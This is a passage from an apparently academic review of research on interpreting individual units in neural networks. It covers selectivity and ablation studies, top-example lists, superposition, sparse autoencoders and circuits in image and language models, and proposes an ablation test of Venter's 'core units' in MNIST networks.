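selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

μ₁ is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average output for all other classes. A unit that is on for only one class scores 1. A unit that responds equally strongly to every image of five digits and to no others scores only 0.38, although its state is just as predictable from the class.

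Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from an MLP trained on MNIST and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured the increase in error on test images. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase error less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

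In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test but also measured accuracy for each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

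The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that switching off more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, but lowered accuracy more in the class most affected. Averaging across classes is a weaker explanation for the MNIST result, because with ten classes the same loss would lower overall accuracy by five points. Duplication between units may matter more for MNIST.

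The largest of 365 losses will often be above zero by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. Removing a single unit caused a larger loss in the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, so the specialisation is a property of individual units.

A unit's selectivity also helps predict which class will be most affected when the unit is switched off. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from each unit's selectivity for every class, using units from three networks. For units in two other networks, it correctly predicted the worst-affected class 38 percent of the time, compared with 0.27 percent for a random guess among the 365 classes.

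### Removing the important units together

Zhou and colleagues next removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. They appear to have chosen the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same images, which would exaggerate the effect.

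Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by using training images to rank the units and validation images to measure the damage from removing them. They used VGG-16 to classify the same 365 kinds of scene and removed units from its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. The table shows the effect on accuracy for the class "ski resort". Accuracy here measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50 percent.

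| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points. So a small group of units can be both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class, even though no single unit in it is essential.

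### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested this by adding a term to the training error that rewarded or penalised average selectivity.

On Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. On CIFAR-10, a network could lose more than half of its selectivity without becoming less accurate, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had moved into weighted combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there as well.

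These results show that networks can classify images well with few selective units, but not that an ordinary network does not rely on the selective units it has. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that how much a network relies on these units varies with the layer and the stage of training. They removed growing numbers of units from ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, either starting with the most selective units or in random order.

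Ranadive and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones, although the selective units mattered more early in training than later. In the last group of layers, the closest counterpart to the deep layers of the sample set studies, removing selective units did more damage throughout training. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers. One possible reason for the difference is that Ranadive and colleagues removed many units together, which exposes duplication among units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar contrast in work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who found selectivity mildly beneficial only when they removed several units at once.

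### Single units and groups in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested groups of units more thoroughly, mostly in language models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group, with six units in six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an".

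To measure damage, they used the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after ablation, which is zero if nothing changes. Removing the six units gave a median of 4.99 on randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", while removing six random units gave values near zero. Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts where the group was known to matter:

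| Units removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest unit and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest unit preserves most of the behaviour when it is the only one left, but removing it alone has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues ran these subset tests with nearly all the other units of the same type in the six layers already switched off, so the rest of the group must have compensated for its removal.

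*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case in two small Llama models. Removing any one, two or three of four critical units did mild damage, but removing all four increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

Other models and behaviours depend on far fewer units, or far more. In a group of units that copies names from earlier in a text, Shilov and colleagues found that removing a single unit raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the outputs of one or two units in each of four language models with their outputs for the opposite statement, which removed 53 to 57 percent of the models' preference for the correct verdict. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked units step by step in two models that process images and text.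 One collapsed at step 5 and the other at step 1,200.

Apart from duplication, switching off a unit can have a small effect because later units were counteracting it. Ahmad and colleagues identified later units that work against the correct verdict in the intact model, in proportion to the signal from the main units. Suppose a main unit adds 10 to the score for the correct answer and causes a later unit to subtract 3. Removing the main unit also removes the opposition, so the score falls by only 7. The later unit is following the same rule as before, although the smaller drop can look as if the network has repaired itself. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 behaved this way. They chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for units in general.

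Some parts of a network matter only after others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined attention heads, which move information between words, in the small language model GPT-2. Eight heads were known to act as backups for three others. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup above another head about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance increased after the three main heads were removed did so 94 percent of the time.

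Switching off even a large group of units can have little effect if other units can substitute for them. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected 53 to 92 of 9,216 units that were useful for recognising text from six AI text generators. Fixing all of them at their average values hardly affected detection for five of the generators, because the classifier that read the units could use thousands of others. For the sixth, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single readable unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper therefore recommends removing a feature's shared direction from all units at once.

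The earlier findings from image classifiers mostly hold. Removing one unit often has little effect, while removing a well-chosen group often has a much larger one, as *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) also found for units specific to classes of sound. But some single units are critical, so a small average effect doesn't mean that every unit is unimportant. The language models also differ from the networks in the sample set studies. In Llama, for example, a unit's output can be negative, so there is no natural off state for defining a sample set.

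### The missing ablation of core units

Venter concludes from relevance maps that core units contain the features most important for classification. The dissertation, including its appendices, reports no ablation of units, and its only masking experiments hide input pixels.

Removing all the core units would be a poor test. In layer 7, the group of 637 zeros has 34 core units and two variation units. Without the core units, only two of the layer's units would still be on, and the network would almost certainly fail regardless of what the core units represent. Keeping only the core units would be too easy a test, because 34 of the 36 active units would remain.

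A fairer experiment would remove equal numbers of both kinds:

1. Identify the core and variation units on training images, then run the ablations on test images with the same activation pattern. All the units under comparison are then on for every image.
2. Remove the group's variation units, then remove every possible set of the same number of core units. For the group of 637 zeros, this means only 561 pairs.
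3. Record accuracy and the margin, which is the score for zero minus the highest score for any other digit. The margin can reveal damage that is too small to change the answer.
4. Compare sets with similar strength, measured by the units' outputs and outgoing weights. Otherwise, core units might appear more important only because they send stronger signals.
5. Remove core units in growing numbers and in many random orders. If the first few removals have little effect and later ones have a large effect, the units probably duplicate one another.
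6. Repeat the experiment in networks trained from other random starting points.

Switching off a variation unit puts it in a state that is normal for the class, but switching off a core unit creates a combination of unit states that never occurred for that digit. Some of the damage could come from this unusual combination rather than from losing the unit. A second test would be to replace the unit's value with values it takes on images of other digits, although a core unit for zeros may be on for some of those digits too.

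If switching off core units reduces the margin much more than switching off variation units of similar strength, the result directly supports Venter's interpretation. If both reduce it equally, being on for the whole class does not make a unit more important to the decision. The experiment should also measure the effect on other digits. A unit that is on for every zero, six and eight could be essential to all three, in which case it would be a core unit for zeros without representing anything specific to them.

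## Reading units from example inputs in larger models

Venter's main network had 1,000 hidden units and sorted images into ten classes. Large models have hundreds of thousands of units and accept almost any text or image, so researchers usually look at the few inputs that produce a unit's highest outputs and rarely list every input that turns it on.

### The top of the list

To list the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network, rank them by the unit's output and keep the top ten or so. They then look for what these inputs have in common. A sample set instead includes every input for which the unit's output is above zero.

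Suppose a unit outputs about 9 for images of a three, 4 for images of a five, 2 for images of an eight and 0 for the other digits. The ten images that activate it most are all threes, so it looks like a detector of threes. Its sample set includes the threes, fives and eights, but does not show that threes activate it most. A top-ten list also always has ten images, so it cannot show whether the unit is on for ten inputs or for nearly all of them.

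Top lists are easy to automate. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with example texts. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each unit, and a second model predicted the unit's outputs from each candidate. The researchers kept the description that gave the best predictions.

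A single description fits a polysemantic unit badly, because such a unit responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that sorts the texts that produce high outputs in a unit into clusters and writes a description for each cluster. The system still starts from high outputs, so it would miss the fives and eights in the example if only threes produced high outputs.

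### What counts as "on" in a language model

ReLU turns every negative weighted sum into exactly zero, which gives a unit a definite off state. Llama 3 uses a smoother function called SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This has the same form as ReLU(z) = z · T(z), but σ rises gradually from 0 to 1, while the switch T jumps. The output is 0.73 for z = 1 and −0.27 for z = −1, so a unit with a negative sum still passes a small negative value to later layers.

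Llama's units also multiply this result by a second weighted sum, u, of the same incoming values. An input that gives a z of 2 and a u of −3 produces an output of −5.3, and one that gives a z of −1 and a u of −3 produces an output of 0.8. Only the second input turns the unit on if "on" means that the output is above zero, and only the first does if "on" means that z is above zero. The unit therefore has a different sample set under each definition, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

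Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, separate the two signs by adding a plus or minus to each unit's label. Another option is to set a threshold. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions work that records whether a unit is above or below a threshold for each input and compares the results with the concepts present. This gives a sample set with an adjustable threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter a great deal, as it did for Dalal and colleagues' skyscraper unit.

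### Random directions

When the inputs that activate a unit most strongly have something in common, the unit seems to detect what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this inference by also listing the top inputs for random directions. A direction's value for an input is a weighted sum of the outputs of all the units in the layer.

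In a network trained on MNIST, the images that most strongly activated a single unit shared features such as a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for random directions in the space of hidden outputs also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left. The same happened with photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that single units have no special role. However, they judged the images by eye and did not count how often the top images for units or for random directions shared a feature.

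Later measurements in image networks support interpreting single units. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which units matched labelled concepts more closely than random directions did, and their own ablation results support the same conclusion. Bau and colleagues found units that matched trees both in a network that classifies scenes and in one that generates them, although neither network was trained with labels for trees.

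Random directions would also be a useful control for sample sets. In the deep layers of the MNIST networks, many images of a class have almost the same activation pattern. If their output strengths are also similar, the class's activations occupy a small part of the layer's space, and a cut-off along almost any direction will put nearly the whole class on one side. Random directions could show the same all-or-none pattern that Davel and colleagues found for units. It would still describe the layer correctly, but it would not be evidence that single units are the right parts to study.

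### One BERT unit with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined how top lists depend on the data. They passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018. For each sentence they recorded the 768 final-layer values that BERT computes for a special marker at the start, and treated each value as a unit.

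The top sentences for unit 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels showed someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list alone would suggest a clear meaning for the unit.

Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list was random:

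| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The high figure for random directions agrees with the 2013 result and adds counts and a baseline.

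Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the arrangement of the sentences in BERT's hidden space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different parts of the space, so each supplies a different group of neighbours. A few unusual sentences appear in many of the top-ten lists. The most isolated 1 percent of the Quora questions filled 48 percent of the places in that collection's lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. The effect remained when the researchers left out the most isolated 10 percent.

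Some units did track the same thing in every collection. The researchers divided each unit's outputs into five levels and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from level to level. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 percent of unit-word pairs. If the levels were in random order and the collections were independent, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect units that predict one particular next word, since their role should be the same in any context. The top texts for the units it studied came from at least two parts of a varied collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit reaches its highest outputs in only one kind of text.

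Part of this result also applies to sample sets. A unit that is on for sevens and no other digit might also be on for half of all letters or road signs, and a sample set made from digits cannot show this. The explanation by neighbours applies less well, because ten extreme sentences can easily come from one small cluster, but a set of thousands of images often cannot.

The kind of unit also differs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between layers that apply an activation function to each unit individually and layers that apply none. Without an activation function, one could rotate the whole space and reverse the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes, so individual values have no special status. The paper gives the running hidden state of a transformer as an example, and BERT's 768 values belong to such a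 state. The ReLU units in the sample set studies do have individual activation functions, so there is more reason to expect them to line up with meaningful features, although nothing guarantees it.

### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues suggest that polysemantic units arise from superposition, their term for a network representing more features than it has units. A network may need to do this, and it can if few of the features occur at once.

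"Toy Models of Superposition" trains small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden values and then recover it. The hidden values have no activation function, and ReLU is applied only to the recovered features. For three equally important and equally rare features stored in two hidden units, the best arrangement has the feature directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 has (−0.5, −0.87). To recover a feature, the network multiplies each hidden value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU.

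| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, the sums for the other two are −0.5, and ReLU sets them to zero. The network therefore recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, at half strength when two occur together, and not at all when all three do. If each feature occurs independently in 5 percent of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.7 percent, so errors are rare. Without ReLU at the output, the trained networks never used superposition.

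Neither unit in the table stands for a single feature. Unit 2 is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, and unit 1 responds to all three. The example does not apply directly to sample sets, because these units have no off state. If ReLU acted on the two units as well, both would be off for feature 3, and the layer would lose that feature.

A layer of ReLU units could still share its units between features. For example, feature 1 could turn on only unit 1, feature 2 only unit 2, and feature 3 both. Each unit's sample set would then mix two features, but the patterns across both units (10, 01 and 11) would separate all three, as long as no two features occur together.

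It is uncertain how much of this happens in the MNIST networks. A deep layer of 100 units can easily represent the ten classes without superposition, but features within a class, such as ways of writing a seven, could outnumber the units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along combinations of units, one can try to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the hidden values of a finished model. In its original form it computes

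f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

where x is the list of hidden values, W holds the trained weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants and f is a list of features, usually much longer than x. A second set of weights rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of f at zero. In the triangle example, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have three features, one for each direction.

These features pass through ReLU, so they have an exact off state. One could therefore define a sample set for each feature even in a model like Llama, whose own units have no exact off state. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts a single neuron, a direction or a sparse autoencoder feature as a unit, since each gives one number per input.

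Papers from 2025 and 2026 list several weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, mostly by citing other work:

- The rebuilt values differ from the originals, and the remaining error has no interpretation.
- One concept can split into several narrower features. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with "a" might stay off for "apple" because another feature already covers that word.
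- Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some expected ones are missing.
- The features depend on the random values at the start of training.
- Methods that learn from labelled examples often perform better.

Arora and colleagues raise the first, second and last of these points, and Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, raise the other two. Both groups propose alternatives, so they have a reason to stress the problems. Absorption would cause a feature's sample set to lack some inputs that clearly contain the feature's concept.

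OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes another approach, which changes the model itself. The researchers trained language models with few connections between units, so that a simple task depends on a small part of the network that a person can trace.

### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose grouping inputs by linear region instead. They argue that directions alone cannot fully explain what a network does, because strength matters too. When they scaled up an image classifier's hidden values for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network's answer changed to cheetah. In a network without activation functions, scaling would not change the answer.

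Their method records the on/off states of all units across several successive layers. Almost every input in a large model has its own pattern, so the method clusters similar patterns by Hamming distance. They credit Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues with clustering the patterns of a small MNIST network in 2015, several years before the first papers on sample sets.

Black and colleagues tested three predictions. The first was that neighboring regions share a single meaning even where single units have several. In GPT2-small, clusters of on/off patterns contained references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers, or phrases for spans of time. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning when judged by eye. Clusters of the full output values looked equally coherent, so the test does not show that on/off patterns work better. Most directions they found with a standard factoring method also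 had one meaning.

The second prediction was that boundaries between regions are denser between inputs of different classes. The test compared pairs of images in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by dividing the Hamming distance between their patterns by the ordinary distance between their hidden values. This ratio was higher for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

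The third prediction, that a direction changes its meaning where it crosses many boundaries, was only partly right. When the researchers scaled hidden values down, they found a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero. When they scaled the values up, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries.

The first two results suggest that on/off patterns are meaningful in larger models, as pattern sample sets are in small ones. They do not support grouping by exact pattern, because the method depends on clusters. GPT-2 also uses GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, so its regions have blurred edges and a pattern of ones and zeros does not determine an exact affine function. Black and colleagues write that they are unsure whether the gains are worth the added complexity.

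### Ranges of activation

Haider and colleagues link each concept to a range of a unit's outputs rather than to its highest outputs. They compute the unit's average output μ and standard deviation σ over the inputs of one class, and assign that class the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. Their units are values of the hidden state, as in the BERT study. Within each class, these values roughly follow a bell curve, so a cut-off at zero has no special meaning.

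One such unit in Llama-3.2-3B was linked to science and technology news. Texts near the average were about computer chips. Texts near the upper end mixed technology with business, as in stories about subscription plans. So a list of top examples could have missed the main topic, although this comparison rests on three texts at each point.

To test the ranges, they tried to make a model unable to recognise one class by setting the outputs of many units to zero, either for every input or only when the output fell in the range for that class. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

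| Model | Texts | Target class, whole units | Other classes, whole units | Target class, ranges | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama | News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama | Emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
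| Llama | Encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Ranges did less damage to the other classes in every row and about the same damage to the target, but in Llama the other classes still lost between 48 and 66 points. Ranges this wide include much of the neighbouring classes, although Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the range for one contains 69 percent of the other's values.

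*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports more overlap between the output ranges of the categories that activate a unit, with less mixing as the output rises. A unit's highest outputs would then be the most reliable to read, unlike in the science and technology unit.

Both papers support the point that on/off states discard useful information about activation strength. A sample set covers a single wide range of activations, from zero upwards. One could divide this range into several and check whether each contains a different kind of input, but Venter did not try this. The ranges that Haider and colleagues found do not apply to sample sets, because ReLU turns the lower part of each bell curve into zero.

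### Single units as parts of a circuit

Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford University, question the belief that single units in language models are too mixed to be useful. They looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that account for a particular behaviour. One test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb after a phrase, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents".

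They scored each unit's contribution with RelP, a method that multiplies the unit's output by a modified gradient and borrows a rule from LRP. They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, fixed all the others at their averages and measured the model's preference for the correct verb. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.6 with only the circuit left unfixed, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also fixed only the circuit, which should remove the preference.

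About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 units gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits of features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller for the same accuracy. Circuits were about 100 times larger when the researchers instead used the values produced after the next set of weights mixes the units together. Those mixed values resemble the ones in the BERT study, while the units that worked well are closer to those in the sample set studies.

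In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. RelP selected 257 units. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions in the database of Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the outputs of each group by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

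They also changed a single unit from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, this switched the answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The unit's description came from example texts, and the intervention confirmed that the unit had a matching effect on the answer. The sample set studies have no such confirmation for any of their units.

The researchers chose the 23 units by hand and left 12 others out of every circuit, so the tidy groups do not show how readable a typical unit is. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to cluster the units.
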